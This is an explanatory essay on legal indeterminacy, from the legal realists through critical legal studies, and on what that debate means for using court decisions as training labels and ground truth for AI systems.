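# Legal indeterminacy and whether law can serve as ground truth for AI

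## What would it mean to use law as ground truth for AI?

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. For a program that sorts photographs of animals, people can easily supply these answers by labelling each picture "cat" or "dog". Ground truth is much harder to get for a system that judges whether an advertisement is misleading or whether an investment manager has served a client badly, because people disagree about such things. Some legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed taking the answers from law. Legislatures and courts have already settled many questions about how people may treat one another and written down the results, and in a democracy they have a better claim to speak for the public than the staff of an AI company.

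The proposal works only where the law has an answer, and legal theorists have argued for about a century about how often it does. Some have held that a skilled lawyer can justify either result in almost any dispute, others that even the most difficult case has a right answer, and many take positions in between. Empirical scholars have counted how often judges disagree and studied what predicts their disagreement. Most of this work was not about AI, but it matters here because a model trained on legal answers inherits any instability in them.

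### Labels, rewards and what a label records

In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026), the legal scholar Jack Boeglin describes three common training methods that matter for the proposal. In supervised learning, developers show the model many examples, each labelled with an answer, such as "violation" for a court case. Training adjusts the model until its own answers match the labels, in the hope that it will then do well on new examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply or carries out a task, and a grader returns a score, called the reward. Training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes somebody acting and works out what reward that person seems to be pursuing.

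All three methods require some agreement among people. Boeglin illustrates this with the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle of whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Nobody can write a model answer, or score a machine's answer, without first taking a side. And if one driver diverts the tram and another stays on the track, a program observing them will find no single aim that explains both choices.

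Labels for court cases can be outcome labels, which record what a court decided, whether or not it decided correctly, or correctness labels, which record what the law requires, whether or not a court has said so. Suppose a statute gives landlords thirty days to return a deposit, and a landlord returns one after forty-five. The tenant sues, but the judge relies on an old copy of the statute that allowed sixty days and finds for the landlord. The tenant doesn't appeal because an appeal would cost more than the deposit. The outcome label is "no violation" and the correctness label is "violation". A model trained on outcome labels learns to predict judges' decisions, including their mistakes, while one trained on correctness labels learns the statute, provided somebody can write those labels reliably. Correctness labels take more work to produce, because a person has to work out the law and may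 also get it wrong, whereas the outcome is already in the court file.

At least some legal questions seem to have a correct answer apart from what courts decide. The Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004), an entry in an online glossary of legal theory, gives an example. A man called Ben spends an afternoon at a California beach, looking at the ocean, reading and talking politics with friends. If a prosecutor charged him on those facts with monopolizing trade under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, a guilty verdict would be legally incorrect, though perjury or a deranged judge could still produce one. Because we can describe that verdict as a mistake, a label recording what a court decided is different from a label recording the legally correct answer.

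In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law as nothing more than "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On that view, a correctness label is itself a forecast. But it is a forecast about courts in general, and a lawyer who shared Holmes's view would still have told the landlord to expect to lose, since most judges would apply the current statute.

### How courts produce answers

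A trial court hears the evidence, finds the facts and applies the law to them. The losing side can usually appeal to a higher court, whose judges mostly accept those findings and look for legal mistakes. In the US federal courts of appeals, a panel of three judges normally hears the appeal, and two votes decide it. A judge who disagrees with the result can publish a dissent giving reasons. Lower courts must follow the higher court's ruling as precedent in later cases of the same kind, and courts generally follow their own earlier rulings too. One dispute can therefore yield several candidate labels: the trial judge's decision, the panel's reversal of it, the 2–1 vote behind the reversal, and any later decision by a still higher court.

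Much also depends on whether lawmakers wrote a rule or a standard. A rule, such as "do not drive more than 60 miles per hour", fixes most of the answer beforehand. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves the answer to whoever assesses the conduct later. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023), the source of both examples, favours standards for instructing AI systems because nobody can list in a rule every situation a machine will meet. (A driver who keeps to 60 may get a dying passenger to hospital too late.) Rules seem to be the safer source of labels, but even simple rules can be applied inconsistently. Nay cites a 2013 experiment in which fifty-two programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. When run on the same driving data, their programs differed significantly in the number and type of tickets they issued.

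### What it means for law to be indeterminate

Legal indeterminacy, in its broad sense, is the failure of legal materials, such as statutes, regulations and earlier decisions, to single out one answer to a legal question. In *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987), the legal theorist Lawrence Solum defined the idea more precisely by comparing the set of all imaginable results in a case with the set of results that a judge could square with the legal materials. The law is determinate if the second set has exactly one member. It is indeterminate in the strict sense if the two sets are identical, so that the materials rule nothing out. It is underdeterminate if the materials rule out some results but leave more than one.

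A criminal statute that sets a prison term of two to five years is underdeterminate about the sentence, because it permits three years or four but not twenty. How much the distinction between underdeterminacy and strict indeterminacy matters for AI depends on the possible labels. If the only labels are "violation" and "no violation", a law that leaves more than one answer open leaves both open, so the distinction disappears. If the label is a prison term or a sum of money, the distinction remains, and a model could usefully learn the limits of the range even where the law doesn't determine a point within it.

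Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, thinks that Solum makes too much of the distinction. In *Legal Indeterminacy* (1995), law is rationally indeterminate when all the legal reasons together do not justify one answer over the others. Those reasons are the legitimate sources of law, the legitimate ways of interpreting them, the legitimate ways of sorting facts into legal categories, and the reasoning that takes a judge from rules and facts to a decision. Leiter argues that anyone worried about whether judges have legal authority for their decisions has cause to worry as soon as these reasons leave two answers open.

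Causal indeterminacy is the separate claim that legal reasons do not explain why a judge reached an answer, whatever those reasons may justify. Leiter finds that critics often confuse the two kinds of indeterminacy, and this confusion can mislead anyone building a dataset. If the law leaves an asylum question open, and one judge always resolves it for the applicant while another always resolves it against, legal reasons justify neither result over the other, yet a clerk who knows which judge is sitting can predict every case. Conversely, a statute may be perfectly clear, but a judge may still decide the case out of dislike for landlords. Political scientists have long tried to measure how much of judges' behaviour comes from law and how much from things like political ideology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* describes. Training a model on outcome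 labels does not separate these influences. The model may score very well on the asylum cases by picking up traces of who the judge was, in which case its accuracy would not be evidence that the law had settled anything.

### Who wants to use law this way

*Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, by John Nay, who founded and runs the company Norm Ai, makes one of the most direct proposals. Nay argues that AI should be aligned with democratically made law because there is no accepted way to decide whose ethics a machine should have. Nay concedes that law also reflects who has held power, but still considers it the most democratic record of a society's values. Under "law as information", developers would treat statutes, judgments and patterns of enforcement as data that give evidence of what people want and how they expect others to read vague instructions. Only humans would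 make new law. Nay places the project in Holmes's tradition of law as prediction, which already leans towards using outcomes as labels.

The January 2023 paper on fiduciaries was an early attempt to build such labels. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or a company director, whom the law obliges to act in another person's interests. Nay began with more than 18,000 US opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. A language model then broke each opinion into steps. Each step had a state of affairs, an action, and a "legal reward" that began "In the eyes of this court" and ended in positive, negative or unsure. In a suit over M&T Bank's employee retirement plan, for instance, the model labelled appointing or removing members of the plan's committee "unsure", and labelled adding six expensive and poorly performing funds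 from a firm the bank had bought "negative". After a further filter, just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.

In the test, models predicted the reward from the state and the action. OpenAI's newest model at the time got 78% right, its predecessor 73%, and a small model from 2020 only 27%. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. Those models are long obsolete, and their scores matter less now than how the labels were made. As worded, the labels record outcomes. Several of the M&T steps open with what the plaintiffs "allege", so a "negative" may record how a court viewed an accusation rather than what it found to be true. The model that scored 78% had also written the labels, and paralegals had not finished checking them. The test also left out every step labelled "unsure", which is where one would look for unsettled law.

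Nay hoped that such data would lead to reinforcement learning with legal feedback, in which court judgments would replace the ratings that developers collect from paid workers or users. Others have since made the idea part of a wider programme called legal alignment, which aims to design AI systems that act in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. The fullest statement of the programme is *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), whose seventeen authors come from law, philosophy and computer science and include Boeglin. They see three uses for law. The first, where the question of ground truth mainly arises, is to apply the content of law to a system as if it were a person, so that it makes no fraudulent claims in an advertisement and respects copyright when building a website. The second is to use legal methods of interpretation to guide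 a system through vague instructions. The third is to use legal relationships, such as that between agent and principal, as patterns for how a system should treat its user.

Kolt and colleagues rest their case mainly on legitimacy. Companies now write the principles that shape their models, mostly without public input, whereas in a democracy the public can watch and influence how laws are made. They call legal compliance a lower bound, necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI, so a label of "lawful" would not mean "good". They grant that law is often indeterminate and contested, but reply that all instructions in ordinary language have this problem, including the companies' own documents, and that legal systems at least have partial remedies in precedent, canons of interpretation and rules about who decides. That seems a fair comparison with company rulebooks. It is less helpful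 to someone who needs labels, because having a procedure to settle disagreements doesn't mean that people agree on the answer beforehand.

### The argument that law is learnable

Boeglin gives the fullest explanation of why a machine could learn law more easily than ethics, and argues that for each of the three training methods, law offers more of what the method needs than the alternatives do.

Supervised learning needs many approved examples. Law has them, since statutes, regulations and official guidance state general principles and reported cases show officials applying them to particular facts. Utilitarianism has no comparable archive of authoritative rulings. Reinforcement learning needs graders who agree. Boeglin claims that lawyers agree about whether an act is legal much more than people agree about whether it is ethical, citing the high share of US trial rulings that survive appeal.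 This comparison somewhat favours law, because it compares trained specialists with the general public. Inverse reinforcement learning needs people who behave consistently enough for an observer to infer their goals. An observer can't learn what is ethical by watching the public, because people often do wrong, but might learn what is legal by watching judges if Holmes was right that law is just what courts can be expected to do. This argument depends heavily on Holmes's definition, which Boeglin calls controversial. It also relies on how judges actually rule, whereas the argument about reinforcement learning relies on lawyers agreeing about which answers are correct.

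Using law as ground truth does not require law to be determinate everywhere, and Boeglin says that it is not always determinate in advance. Parts of tax and property law may be definite enough to program as a decision tree. Elsewhere, law's advantage over ethics is that a court must eventually decide, even if only after the event, while philosophers can debate the trolley problem indefinitely. The court's decision provides an outcome label, but a system choosing what to do needs that label before the ruling, when people may not be able to write it. Boeglin replies that a system guiding its own conduct needs less from the law than a judge resolving other people's disputes does.

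The three claims about learnability are factual, so researchers can test them. They can check whether there are many decided cases on the questions a system will actually face, and how many of those decisions later courts have left standing. They can give several judges the same file and count how often the answers differ. They can also test whether the text of a statute or the name of the judge better predicts a ruling. Empirical research cannot establish other parts of the argument, such as the claim that what courts do is what law requires, or the claim that laws a legislature made for people have authority over the design of machines.

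## Why did the legal realists hold that rules do not decide cases?

A model can learn law from decided cases only if something regular connects the facts of a case with its result. In the 1920s and 1930s the legal realists, a loose group of American judges and law professors, argued that legal rules do much less to determine results than written judgments suggest. Most of them still thought that courts were fairly predictable, and they tried to find out why.

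The realists attacked formalism, the view that a judge takes the applicable rule, adds the facts and deduces the result. Some cases do look like this. *Rethinking Legal Realism* (Leiter, 1997) imagines a rule that sets a fifty-dollar fine for driving faster than 55 miles per hour. If the police clock a driver above that speed, the driver must pay. Formalists generalise from such cases and hold that judges respond mainly to legal reasons, such as statutes, precedents and what follows from them. Historians disagree about whether the lawyers the realists attacked believed that law always yields one answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the view that they did, because the realists' arguments would otherwise make little sense.

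### Holmes and the prediction theory

Holmes had attacked this view a generation earlier in *The Path of the Law*. He recalled an eminent judge who never let a decision go until he was absolutely sure it was right. People who think this way treat a dissent as a mistake in arithmetic that more care would have prevented. Holmes replied that a lawyer can put any conclusion into logical form. For example, a court can always read an unstated condition into a contract and then deduce the result. But the court adds the condition because of some belief about policy or about how people in that business behave, and logic doesn't supply that belief.

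Holmes based his definition of law as prophecies about courts on what clients pay lawyers to find out, which is whether a court will take their money or jail them. To see the law clearly, he advised looking at it as a "bad man" would, who cares nothing for ethics but very much wants to avoid losing his money or going to jail. A legal duty is then a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing or omitting certain things.

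The best-known objection to this theory comes from the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. If law is a prediction of what the court will do, a judge who asks what the law requires is asking what she herself will do. She could never get the law wrong, because whatever she decided would make her prediction true. A trial judge might avoid this problem by predicting what the court of appeal would do, but judges on the highest court have no higher court to predict. Leiter replies that Hart mistook the realists for philosophers defining the word "law", when they wanted to explain decisions to lawyers who must anticipate them. This reply is more convincing for the later realists than for Holmes, who did offer a definition. Still, Holmes was addressing people who would advise clients, and the theory works well for them. It does not help a judge, or a program doing a judge's job, work out which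 decision would be correct.

### Llewellyn's opposed canons

Holmes was rather vague about how a judge could reach either result without breaking the rules of legal reasoning. Karl Llewellyn, a Columbia law professor who led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for American sales law, explained how in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons* (Llewellyn, 1950), starting with precedent. Suppose a court once held a railway liable for a suitcase that vanished from its luggage van, and wrote that anyone who carries goods for payment is liable for their loss. A coach company then loses a passenger's bicycle. A later court can read the railway case strictly, as binding only for the rule its result required, which covers only railways. It can also read the case loosely, as binding for the rule the court announced, which covers coaches too. Lawyers accept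 both readings. Llewellyn counted 26 ways in which one good state court handled its own precedents in a single day's published opinions, with up to six in the same opinion, and thought all of them correct.

Statutes give judges the same freedom. Courts interpret them using canons, which are general maxims for reading legal texts. Llewellyn listed 28 canons under the heading "Thrust" and paired each with an opposing canon, under "Parry", that courts also accept.

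One of the thrusts is *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), which says that general words following a list cover only things of the same general kind as those on the list. For example, a town ordinance might forbid residents to keep "cattle, sheep, pigs or other animals", and a resident might keep thirty greyhounds in the back yard. Cattle, sheep and pigs are farm livestock, so "other animals" means other livestock, such as goats. Greyhounds are not livestock, so the resident wins. The parry is that a court may use the canon only to help find a statute's meaning, not to make the statute narrower than the lawmakers intended. The council passed the ordinance after complaints about noise and smell, and thirty greyhounds produce a lot of both. On this argument the town wins, and a court could respectably publish either argument.

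But the town's argument depends on those complaints. If the council had been trying to stop a cattle disease, the resident would have won under both canons. Many of Llewellyn's pairs work this way. For instance, courts apply plain language as written unless a literal reading would have absurd results or defeat the statute's evident purpose. This rule and its exception leave two answers open only where lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the exception applies. The town also could not use either canon to prosecute a resident for growing tomatoes. The canons are good evidence that law is underdeterminate in disputed cases, but they do little to show that judges can justify whatever they like.

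Llewellyn didn't think that rules could decide cases. He estimated that in about six appeals out of ten, the court sees the sense of the situation so clearly that lining up the authorities is almost automatic. In the rest, the choice depends on the court's tradition, its members' temperament and, above all, what they think would be a sensible result. The tradition can change while the statutes stay the same. Llewellyn thought that American courts read statutes freely, for their purpose, between 1820 and 1850, and rigidly between 1880 and 1910. If so, two cases with the same facts and the same statutory wording could have different outcome labels in 1840 and 1900.

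### Frank on facts and Hutcheson on hunches

Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, thought that much of the uncertainty arose before anybody applied the rules. Suppose the law clearly requires a driver who enters a junction on a red light to pay for the resulting crash. One witness swears that the light was red and another that it was green. The judge or jury has to decide which witness to believe, and the traffic rule doesn't help them choose. Frank, who came to call himself a fact sceptic, thought that a judge's whole life history affects which witness the judge believes and what the judge then thinks fair. In his summary, the conventional theory multiplies the rule by the facts to get the decision, but he thought the decision was the product of the stimuli affecting the judge and the judge's personality.

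Better drafting might fix the problem with the greyhounds, but it can't make witnesses reliable. Appeals seldom help either, because appeal courts mostly leave findings of fact alone. A dataset built from written judgments hides the problem, because each judgment states the facts as the judge found them. A model could learn to apply the traffic rule perfectly to those stated facts and still be unable to predict the outcome of a trial.

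Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that judges decide by a hunch, an intuitive sense of what is right or wrong in the particular case. Frank found a similar admission in a letter by James Kent, a celebrated New York judge of the early nineteenth century. Kent wrote that he first mastered the facts and saw where justice lay, and only then searched the legal authorities, where he almost always found principles to suit his view.

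Such confessions are weak evidence that rules don't matter. They are a few judges' memories of their own thinking, and Kent claimed only that the moral sense decided the court "half the time". A hunch may also come from legal training, so the rules may have helped to form a conclusion that the judge reached before consulting them. After twenty years of contract cases, a judge may see at a glance who should win, much as an experienced doctor recognises measles before listing the symptoms.

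### Regular results without the stated rules

Most realists thought that different judges respond to recurring types of situation in much the same way. Frank thought instead that each judge's peculiarities settle the result, which would mean that nobody but the judge could predict it.

Herman Oliphant, another law professor, tested this idea in 1928 on promises not to compete in business. Courts had enforced some of these promises and struck down others, and the decisions seemed to conflict until Oliphant sorted the cases by their facts. Courts had refused to enforce employees' promises not to compete with an employer after leaving, but had enforced promises by people selling a business not to compete with the buyer. Oliphant thought that the employee cases matched the labour guilds' regulations of the time, which the opinions never mentioned, and that the sale cases made economic sense.

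Llewellyn found something similar in a line of New York cases about rejected goods. Under the stated rule, a buyer who rejected a shipment and formally listed objections gave up all other objections. The courts sometimes applied this harshly, even to buyers who may not have known about the other defects. Llewellyn found that in each of the harsh cases, the market price had fallen and the buyer was trying to get out of a bad bargain. The courts were using a rule about objections to make merchants keep their word.

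Underhill Moore, the most scientifically minded of the realists, wanted a formula and tried to measure how far a bank could depart from normal practice in handling cheques before a court would rule against it. Max Radin suggested that judges respond alike because they know the standard transactions from their own experience as citizens and lawyers. Leiter, who is sympathetic to the realists, admits that they did little more than hint at an explanation for why judges would respond alike.

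If the realists were right about these cases, a model could predict results without learning the rules that courts recite. Given enough non-compete cases, it might well learn to distinguish employees from sellers on its own. But to predict the New York cases, it would need data showing that the price had fallen, and courts may leave the price out of an opinion if they don't treat it as legally relevant. A model trained on the courts' stated reasons would learn a rule about rejection notices and miss the effect of the falling price.

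Lawyers can also turn a pattern of this kind into law. Oliphant called his article *A Return to Stare Decisis* (the doctrine of following precedent) because he wanted rules specific enough to match what courts were doing. Llewellyn's commercial code requires merchants to observe reasonable standards of fair dealing in their trade, so a judge who enforces the customs of the trade is also applying the rule.

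The evidence for situation types is weaker than these examples suggest. Oliphant and Llewellyn sorted the decisions into types only after reading them. They could also explain a decision either by the norms of the trade or by what was economically best, and few results would fit neither. Their best examples come from commerce, where judges can look to established customs, but a court deciding whether the police may search a car has no trade custom to enforce.

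### Leiter's reconstruction

Leiter combined these ideas into one theory, according to which judges respond primarily to the facts of a case, including facts that no legal rule makes relevant. Causes that many judges share, such as their professional background, determine how they respond, which makes general predictions possible. Frank agreed that judges' responses have causes but thought the causes differed from judge to judge. Leiter thinks later writers mistook Frank's extreme position for that of the whole movement.

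Leiter also limits the claim mostly to cases that reach appeal. The realists' own writings support this well. Llewellyn wrote in 1931 about cases "doubtful enough to make litigation respectable". Radin thought that law looks less stable than it is because courts are mainly asked to decide marginal cases. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Llewellyn's book *The Theory of Rules* repeatedly insists that rules can and often do guide judges. It also attributes the opposite impression to scholars' habit of studying appeals.

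The legal philosopher Leslie Green has asked what entitles Leiter to stop there (Leiter Reports, 2009). If judges can choose between opposed canons in a hard appeal, they can presumably do so in Newt's speeding case too. Leiter answers in *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis* (Leiter Reports, 2024) that the legitimate methods are those lawyers in fact accept, so how far indeterminacy reaches is an empirical matter. Newt's lawyer could argue that the speed limit exists for safety and that the road was empty, but if other lawyers would not take this seriously, the law on speeding remains determinate. That seems right, but it means that an easy case could become hard if lawyers began to accept such arguments.

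### Does one kind of indeterminacy imply the other?

Leiter infers causal indeterminacy from rational indeterminacy. He argues that because legal reasons leave more than one answer open, they can't explain the judge's choice. This inference relies on an assumption he makes in a footnote, that reasons which do not justify a decision are not enough to make a rational judge reach it.

Suppose the judge in the greyhound case rules for the town. Legal reasons explain why she was choosing between these two results, but they can't fully explain why she chose the town, because equally good legal reasons supported the resident. Something besides legal reasons must have settled her choice, so Leiter's inference holds so far.

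The further cause may have been a small accident rather than politics, fairness or anything else an observer could use to predict the judge's decision. Perhaps the town's lawyer spoke last and argued well, and she mistakenly concluded that the ordinance's purpose settled the matter. She then decided for a legal reason, even though it did not defeat the opposing one. She could also have reached that result without making a mistake, on the view that *Permissive Justification* (2014) defends, which is that a judge may properly choose either of two results when good reasons support each and neither set defeats the other. If such accidents decide most close cases, the law is rationally indeterminate and the results show no pattern to learn.

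*The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, by Pi, makes a stronger version of the inference. It offers a proof that neither precedents nor statutes can constrain the correct outcome of any dispute, from which Pi concludes that any regularity in decisions must have causes outside the law. Even if the proof is sound, that conclusion depends on what counts as law. If judges decide alike because they all learned the same way of reading statutes at law school, the cause would be partly legal, because Leiter counts methods of interpretation among legal reasons.

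Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, distinguishes the claim that a right answer exists from the claim that lawyers can find it, and argues that the realist critique does not refute the first claim and only modestly weakens the second. The existence of a right answer would be little help to someone writing correctness labels if nobody could identify it.

Leiter also concludes that where legal reasons fail to single out one result as justified, scholars should stop looking for a theory that tells judges how to decide and instead study what causes their decisions. Greenberg (2012), in *Implications of Indeterminacy*, objects that indeterminacy, even if real, would not justify replacing one project with the other. The objection has force because the greyhound judge still has to rule, and a perfect forecast of her ruling would give her no reason to make it.

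### What would count as evidence?

Formalists expect judges to agree because they apply the same rule, while Llewellyn expected them to agree because they see the same kind of situation, so agreement alone can't show which theory is right. Testing them requires cases in which the rule and the situation point to different results. If formalism is right, changing the rule while keeping the facts the same should change the result. If realism is right, that change should matter little in contested appeals, while a legally irrelevant fact, such as a fall in the market price, should matter a good deal. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on real judges. They can also compare states with different rules for the same kind of transaction, or decisions made before and after a legislature changes a rule.

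Giving many judges the same case file would help to test Frank's theory against Llewellyn's. Frank's theory predicts scattered answers with no pattern an outsider could find, while Llewellyn's predicts that judges with similar professional experience will mostly agree. Evidence that judges enforce a speed limit would refute neither theory, because even Frank's colleagues accepted that rules settle many disputes. Researchers therefore have to identify contested cases beforehand, for example by asking lawyers to predict the outcomes and selecting cases where their predictions differ. If researchers instead classified a case as contested only after finding that the rule had not decided it, no evidence could count against realism.

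The realists who claimed that judges decide cases in regular patterns also need successful predictions to support that claim. Holmes expected the future of legal study to belong to "the man of statistics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relying on a 2007 assessment, concludes that the best social-scientific models of judicial decisions do only slightly better than a coin toss. However, those models relied largely on judges' political attitudes, so they hardly tested Oliphant and Llewellyn's claims about types of situation.

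## Did critical legal studies show that law is indeterminate everywhere?

Most of the realists confined their claims to disputed appeals. In the 1970s and 1980s, some left-wing American law professors went much further and argued that a judge could justify any result in any case. Their movement, critical legal studies, held its first conference in 1977. A bibliography of the movement, cited in Husson's *Expanding the Legal Vocabulary*, soon listed over 180 authors and more than 500 works. According to *The Reception of Jacques Derrida in American Critical Legal Studies* (2024), the movement's most important theoretical event was the rediscovery of legal realism, which its members combined with ideas from Marxism, existentialism and literary theory.

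If law were indeterminate everywhere, nobody could reliably label legal answers as correct or incorrect, even in speeding cases. Critical legal scholars made several arguments for this broad claim, and some cover much more law than others.

### Opposed principles in the same body of law

Kennedy, a Harvard law professor, gave the movement its argument from contradiction in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1976). He found two opposed outlooks in American contract law. Under individualism, people may pursue their own interests within the rules and must look after themselves. Under altruism, people owe one another some sharing and sacrifice, and courts should enforce these duties. Individualists tend to prefer rules, which tell people exactly how far they may go, while altruists tend to prefer standards such as good faith.

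Skelly Wright, a judge Kennedy admired, faced this choice in 1965. A furniture store in Washington had sold goods on credit to a woman living on public assistance. Under the contract, she owed something on every item until she had paid for all of them, so when she fell behind on a stereo, the store claimed things she had bought years earlier. An individualist would enforce the contract because she signed it and businesses need to know that their contracts will hold, while an altruist would refuse because the store had taken advantage of her. Wright ruled that courts could refuse to enforce unconscionable terms and sent the case back to the trial court.

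Kennedy thought the law gave judges no way to decide which outlook to follow. Balancing the two would require a common unit of measurement, and he thought there wasn't one. Most lawyers also half believe in both, so a judge may follow one for a long time and then suddenly switch.

Contract law also contains opposed rules, like Llewellyn's opposed canons. Suppose a mill agrees to supply a bakery with flour for $500 a month and then demands $700. The bakery agrees but later refuses to pay the extra. Under the traditional rule the bakery can refuse, because the mill gave nothing new in return for the bakery's promise to pay more. But a judge may find that the two sides cancelled the old contract and made a new one at $700. Following the realists, Kennedy thought that skilful judges used these rules to hide a decision about whether one side had forced the other to agree. If so, the results may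 follow an unstated pattern, as they did in Llewellyn's New York cases about rejected goods.

Roberto Unger made a related argument in a 1983 essay later reissued as *The Critical Legal Studies Movement* (Unger, 2015). Contract law has a principle of freedom to contract and a counterprinciple that contracts should not undermine family and community life. The counterprinciple helps explain why courts hesitate to enforce promises between husband and wife. Lawyers usually treat it as a minor exception, and Unger wanted them to see how different the law would look if they gave it more room. His project started from existing legal materials, and as Solum points out, there would be little reason to rework those materials if they had no effect on decisions.

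Kennedy's claim that "there is no core" covers less law than it seems to. He was replying to scholars who thought that the two outlooks conflicted only at the edges of the law and that judges agreed about a core. His next sentence is about every occasion for lawmaking, which is when a judge has to choose a rule. He also accepted that a rule setting the age of majority at 21 lets an official decide without asking who is mature.

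Solum argues that a conflict over what justifies a rule does not necessarily make the rule itself indeterminate. A US federal rule gives customers three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. The three days are a compromise between self-reliance and protection, but nobody has to rank those principles to see that a customer who cancels after a month is too late. The conflict matters again if the salesman lied about the deadline and a court must decide whether to make an exception. Solum accepts that when judges use a rule's purpose to decide how to apply it, disagreement about the purpose makes the results less certain.

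### Can a rule determine how people apply it?

Mark Tushnet, another critical scholar, raised a doubt that would affect even the cancellation deadline. *Following the Rules Laid Down* (Tushnet, 1983) attacks two theories meant to limit judges' discretion under the US Constitution. Under one, judges should follow the intentions of the people who wrote it, and under the other, they should apply general principles consistently. Tushnet thought a judge could make almost any decision consistent with earlier ones, because a set of precedents, like the series 1, 3, 5, 7, can fit more than one rule. The next two numbers are 9 and 11 if the rule is to list the odd numbers, but 11 and 13 if it is to list 1 and then the odd primes.

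A court can state its rule in words, but the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that words also need interpretation. A signpost, for example, doesn't show whether travellers should go towards its pointed end or its blunt one. Saul Kripke developed the puzzle in 1982 with an example from arithmetic. A girl has never added numbers as large as 57. Her teacher asks for 68 plus 57, and she says 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so to be consistent she should have said 5. Her earlier sums can't refute this, because they fit both operations. If she says that she learned a general method, such as counting out two piles of stones and then counting them together, the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

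Solum applies the puzzle to a rule that motor vehicles must stop at red lights. The words alone don't exclude a reading in which a blue Mercedes is not a "motor vehicle" on Tuesdays. Solum replies that this is only a logical possibility and that no judge would act on it, just as nobody acts on the thought that they might be a brain in a vat. Kripke's own solution was that people count as following a rule when their answers match those of their community often enough. Few Wittgenstein scholars accept Kripke's reading, and Wittgenstein went on to write that the puzzle rests on a misunderstanding.

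The puzzle also gives no reason to single out law, since it applies equally to recipes and to AI companies' rulebooks. It does support the more modest point that wording produces definite results only among people who already agree on how to use it. Tushnet used this against the constitutional theories, arguing that they could restrain judges only if judges already shared so much that they didn't need the theories. The number series also matters in practice to anyone training a model, because many different rules fit the same finite set of decided cases. A model may learn one that matches every past decision but gives an answer on new facts that no lawyer would accept.

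### Easy cases and narrower claims

Solum refutes the claim that every case is open by pointing out that the first paragraph of his article does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal, who would lose if he sued over it. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer had already argued in *Easy Cases* (1985) that clear law is very common.

Girardeau Spann, a critical scholar, challenged one of the clearest rules in the US Constitution, the requirement that the president be at least thirty-five. Spann argued that the rule's purpose may be to ensure maturity, so a court could admit a precocious candidate of thirty-four. Solum answers that the rule would still exclude an immature eleven-year-old, which makes it underdeterminate rather than indeterminate. This doesn't help much in labeling the thirty-four-year-old, who is either eligible or not. Solum has a better answer, similar to Leiter's point about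 speeding, that an argument the legal profession would not accept doesn't make a question open. Spann's argument seems to be of that kind.

Several critical scholars made narrower claims. Tushnet wrote that "in any interesting case any reasonably skilled lawyer can reach whatever result" the lawyer wants, and suggested in a footnote that a case might count as interesting whenever some lawyer thought it worth pursuing. Solum objects that lawyers often bring cases they are certain to win, while the other side keeps litigating to gain time. If "interesting" instead means "unsettled", Tushnet's claim is true by definition and doesn't tell us how many such cases there are.

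Joseph Singer argued that a decision can be predictable even when legal arguments don't determine it. An observer might predict it from the type of court, the customs of local businesses and the judge's ideology. Robert Gordon accepted that legal rules produce regular results but denied that they have to, because a change in the political climate could lead judges to apply the same rules in the opposite way. Both views allow for reliable outcome labels, at least while conditions stay the same. But as with the two asylum judges, a predictable decision is not necessarily one the law requires.

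Solum thinks the critical scholars overestimated how much of law is unsettled because they taught from casebooks. Editors fill these books with difficult appeals because such cases make good teaching material. Clare Dalton, who claimed that legal doctrine can't give determinate answers to particular disputes, took most of the material for her article on contract law from a single casebook.

### The judge who wants a different result

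Kennedy later gave a more careful account of when law constrains a judge. In *Freedom and Constraint in Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1986), he imagined himself as a judge whose first impression of the law conflicts with "how-I-want-to-come-out". As Hogan (2015) summarises the story in *The Misplaced Role of Phenomenology in Duncan Kennedy's Theory of Legal Interpretation*, bus drivers in Boston are on strike, and some are lying down in front of buses that non-union drivers are trying to take out. The company asks for an injunction, a court order to stop them. The judge supports the strikers, but the law appears to forbid workers from interfering with their employer's buses.

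He looks for a way out, and considers whether the First Amendment protects the protest as speech. He works through earlier cases, policy arguments and other readings of the rule, and begins to feel that he has some freedom. But he has sworn to uphold the law, and if he justifies his decision badly, other lawyers will criticise it and he will have less authority in future cases.

In *A Left Phenomenological Critique of the Hart/Kelsen Theory of Legal Interpretation* (2007), Kennedy compares legal materials to a craftsman's medium. A woodcarver can carve a block of oak into many shapes, but some will split it, and the carver may have to try them to find out which. Similarly, for Kennedy, calling a rule determinate means that the judge failed, in the time available, to change what it first seemed to mean. The outcome depends on the judge's time, strategy and skill as well as on the rule, and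 Kennedy doesn't think anyone can isolate the rule's contribution. He explicitly rejects both "global indeterminacy" and the idea that there is always a correct interpretation.

Hogan objects that Kennedy's story fits the opposing theory better. The judge first experiences the rule as clear, and the simplest explanation is that it is clear. Besides, a law clerk or a law firm partner may experience the same rule quite differently. Hogan is right that one imagined judge's feelings can't show what makes a rule clear. But Kennedy also claims that enough work can make a clear case contestable without any change in the facts or the statute, and that claim doesn't depend on feelings. Researchers could test it by giving some lawyers an hour and others a month to argue for the weaker side, then asking judges whether either set of arguments might succeed.

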